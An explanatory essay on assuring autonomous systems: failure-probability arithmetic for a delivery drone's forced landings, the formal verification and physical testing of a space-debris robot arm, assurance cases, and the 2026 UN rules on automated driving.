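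The engineers could improve the perception contract by adding the label "unknown". Zheng and colleagues recommend that a contract for a learned perception component also cover the evidence for each classification, how long it stays valid and the conditions in which it should be reliable. If perception labels the ground under a cover "unknown", the drone's policy treats the car park as a place where people may be hidden, and landing there ranks as worse than crossing the geofence. Rule-following then permits a landing in the field, and the drone lands there. Perception still has to recognise an awning as something that blocks its view, but this is easier than counting the people underneath.

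### How the chances of failure add up

No perception system is right every time, so engineers also need to know how often the assumptions fail. Suppose that in a forced landing:

- perception gives a wrong label with probability 0.001
- the position estimate is off by more than 3 metres with probability 0.0001
- the clearance record is out of date with probability 0.00001

The chance that at least one of these assumptions fails is at most their sum:

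0.001 + 0.0001 + 0.00001 = 0.00111

This limit holds whether or not the failures are related. If they are independent, the exact figure is 1 − 0.999 × 0.9999 × 0.99999, or about 0.00110989. If the two rarer failures happen only when perception also fails, the figure is 0.001. It cannot be lower, because perception alone fails that often.

Even if the engineers proved every line of the landing software correct, the labels it receives would be wrong just as often. Eliminating the other two failures completely would only lower the limit from 0.00111 to 0.001, whereas halving the rate of wrong labels would lower it to 0.00061. The engineers should therefore work on perception first, although proofs about the landing software are probably easier to produce.

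The figure could be higher than the chance that someone gets hurt, because a wrong label may concern a site that the drone would never have chosen. But it also leaves out any unwritten assumptions, and a mistake in the proofs would add to the risk.

The smallest probabilities may also have the weakest support. By the 3/n rule, the engineers would need 3,000 failure-free trials to support a rate of at most 0.001 with 95% confidence, but 300,000 to support 0.00001. If they ran only 3,000 failure-free trials for each of the three assumptions, the combined limit would be 0.003. Their confidence that all three individual limits hold could be as low as 85%, because each has a 5% chance of being wrong.

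A second sensor can lower the risk if it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose a thermal camera misses people at 1% of occupied sites. If its failures are independent of the main camera's, both cameras miss the people at one occupied site in 100,000. But an awning may block both cameras. Farrell and colleagues describe a mine-inspection drone whose engineers included a dependent failure analysis, which looks for causes that could make several parts fail at once. Without such an analysis, engineers should not multiply the two rates.

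### A robot arm for space debris

The most complete of these studies combines a proof with simulation, physical trials and monitors. In *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022) studied a robot arm that captures spent rocket motors by the nozzle. The software was almost finished when they started to verify it. They wrote 20 requirements, beginning with two general ones: the spacecraft must grasp the target at the best point and pull it closer, and the spacecraft must not collide with the target.

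The researchers modelled two software components in Dafny. One cleans up the camera's three-dimensional image, and the other chooses where to grasp. They proved that the models met five of the requirements. Runtime monitors covered eight requirements, one of which they had also proved. For three others, which had neither a proof nor a monitor, the researchers placed the camera at the right distance, kept the target still and watched the arm move.

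The cleaned-up image must never be empty, but a filter that removes distant points might remove every point. To make the proof possible, the verified version returns the original image in that case. This compromise satisfies the requirement, but the next component may then look for a grasping point in an image that still includes the background. A contract between the two components could prevent this by requiring every remaining point to belong to the target.

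The simulated arm met its requirements, but the physical arm initially violated two of them. It did not pull the target far enough because a safety mode restricted its movement. It also could not always grip with the required 180 newtons, which was the gripper's maximum force. The researchers changed the required force to between 100 and 180 newtons and cut the minimum pulling distance by a third.

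Changing a requirement after a failed test is reasonable if the requirement was wrong, but the new one needs its own justification. The researchers chose the new range of forces through experiments, which show that the weaker grip works on a laboratory model but not that it would hold a real rocket motor in orbit.

To test the monitors, the researchers reduced the grip to 40 newtons. The target slipped out of the gripper, and the monitors reported that the arm had violated the requirements for force and pulling distance. The proof that the software chose a good grasping point was still valid. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), a later review of the project, describes the monitors' purpose as bridging the gap between system models and reality, which is where this fault lay. In these experiments, though, the monitors read log files after each run, so they could not have prevented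 the loss of the target.

### Can confidence be added up?

Researchers disagree about how to express the combined strength of evidence from different layers. Farrell and colleagues proposed a simple score in their planetary-rover paper. They listed three kinds of technique (testing, simulation-based testing and formal methods) and marked which ones engineers could apply to each of the rover's four components.

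| Component | Testing | Simulation | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Yes | No | No |
| Planner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Route-choosing agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware interface | Yes | Yes | No |

Nine of the twelve cells contain "yes", so confidence in the whole system was scored as 75%. The reasoning was that a proof usually covers a simplified system while tests cover the real code, so each makes up for a weakness of the other. The handover study supports this, since each method revealed something another had missed.

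The percentage is much harder to defend. If the rover's engineers skip the only test of its vision system, the score falls to 8/12, the same as if they skipped one of the planner's three checks, but now nobody has checked the vision system. If they instead add a data logger and check it in all three ways, the score rises to 12/15, or 80%, although the rover is no safer. The score also does not depend on whether the checks passed or how thorough they were.

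The number of techniques used also doesn't show how much they have in common. Two checks that each miss 10% of faults will together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but they may miss the same 10% if both rely on the same wrong specification. *Safe-ROS* (2025), an architecture for robots in safety-critical settings, combines model checking with an automatic correctness proof and cites the handover study as a precedent. Both checks need a formal requirement, and if they use the same mistranslated one, their results will agree and both be wrong. A physical trial in which people judge the robot's behaviour is more likely to reveal the mistake.

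Supporters of a score could reply that engineers already make rough judgements about confidence, and that a number makes those judgements easier to compare and challenge. Farrell and colleagues presented their score as a starting point and planned to investigate it further. The 2020 paper by Cardoso and colleagues keeps a similar table but gives no percentage. In 2026, Zheng and colleagues still listed combining evidence as an open research challenge.

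Engineers can combine the probabilities of defined events if they know how the events are related, as in the sum that gave 0.00111. Using two kinds of check is not an event with a probability. For now, the table of techniques is more useful than the score because it shows that the vision system has the least support.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It keeps different kinds of evidence separate and explains how each supports a conclusion. Its writers divide one general claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly, and they record the assumptions behind each step. The workshop report by Farrell and colleagues describes an underwater vehicle whose developers used Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way to draw such an argument as a diagram.

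For the drone, the general claim might be that it is acceptably safe for daytime deliveries over one particular town. Part of the case could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The drone stops before it hits an obstacle | A proof, plus physical stops with heavy parcels | It can brake at 5 m/s² or more |
| It enters the geofence only with clearance or in a justified emergency | Program model checking | Its clearance record is current |
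| It picks the least harmful landing site it knows of | Program model checking, plus residents' review of the priorities | Its labels for the sites are correct |
| It rarely labels an occupied site "empty" | 3,000 independent test images without a mistake | The images resemble the town |
| It rarely has to make a forced landing | Battery and motor records | The supplier has not changed the parts |

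The third claim assumes what the fourth is about, which shows that a proof about priorities depends on a test of perception. The last claim matters for the earlier arithmetic because, if one delivery in 100,000 ends in a forced landing, the chance that a delivery involves both a forced landing and a failed assumption is at most about one in 90 million. A more reliable battery might therefore reduce the risk more than another proof would.

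A good reviewer looks for flaws in the argument. For example, someone who knows the town might ask whether the 3,000 images include market days. If they do not, the engineers can collect more images, ban flights near the market or weaken the claim. If the battery supplier changes, the engineers would have to recheck the last claim but not the clearance rule.

The main weakness of assurance cases is that the people who write them usually want the system approved. They may choose favourable evidence, split the general claim into smaller ones that fail to cover an awkward hazard, or write so much that nobody reads it all. An argument can be neatly diagrammed and still be unsound. The case needs a reviewer who is independent of the developers and has the power to reject it.

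### The UN regulation on automated driving

A regulator that relies on assurance cases has to decide what they must contain. On 24 June 2026, a vehicle standards forum of UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, adopted rules based on this approach. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The regulations use the term "safety case" for an assurance case. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a safety case must show that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market.

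The forum adopted two texts. One is a Global Technical Regulation, which governments can use as a framework for their own rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises what the proposal for it required of manufacturers:

- a safety management system
- virtual tests, track tests and real-world tests
- a safety case showing that the system can perform the whole driving task safely
- monitoring and reporting after the vehicles enter service

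The other text is UN Regulation 185, which sets common provisions for approving vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs lists cars, buses and lorries among the categories covered, but the regulation does not cover drones.

According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft required a system to be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". It also made the manufacturer's safety management system subject to audit. The auditor examines how the company develops, produces and monitors its vehicles, because no set of tests can cover every situation or every later version of the software.

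In March, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a representative of Japan who helped lead the work told the forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass/fail tests. This lets a manufacturer choose techniques that suit its design, but it also means that two authorities could judge the same evidence differently. They could easily disagree about simulations, so the draft guidance includes a framework for assessing whether a simulation is credible.

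The table shows what each of the regulation's methods can reasonably be expected to reveal about reactions, rules and principles. The regulation itself does not divide driving into these categories.

| Method | Reactions | Rules | Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Whether engineers recheck braking after a change | Whether they track changes in traffic law | Whether anyone is responsible for setting priorities |
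| Simulation | Dangerous manoeuvres in many conditions | Many combinations of rules and road users | Staged dilemmas, if somebody judges the choices |
| Track tests | Measured braking and steering | Staged signs, signals and junctions | A few staged dilemmas |
| Road tests | Ordinary driving on real surfaces | Local signs and unusual road layouts | Very little, because dilemmas are rare |
| In-service reporting | Crashes and equipment failures | Violations, if manufacturers must report them | Rare choices, after the vehicle has made them |

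Coverage is best for the reactions layer, where a test team can measure whether a car brakes as well as a careful driver would. The rules layer also has fairly good coverage, because a competent driver obeys traffic law and an assessor can usually tell whether a car did. Coverage also depends heavily on what manufacturers have to report. A scheme that collected only crash reports would have missed Waymo's school bus violations.

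The principles layer has the weakest coverage. GlobalAutoRegs describes draft guidance that covers performance in normal, critical and failure situations. In a critical situation, a car may have to choose between two harms. Comparing the car with a competent and careful driver does not settle which harm is worse, because careful drivers would disagree. An assessor can still reject a choice that no such driver would make, such as hitting a pedestrian to avoid a parked car.

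In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the regulations but called them the start of an evolving framework rather than definitive validation of the technology. National authorities could fill part of the gap in the principles layer without waiting for a new text by asking each manufacturer to include in its safety case how the vehicle ranks possible harms, who approved that ranking and which tests show that the vehicle follows it.
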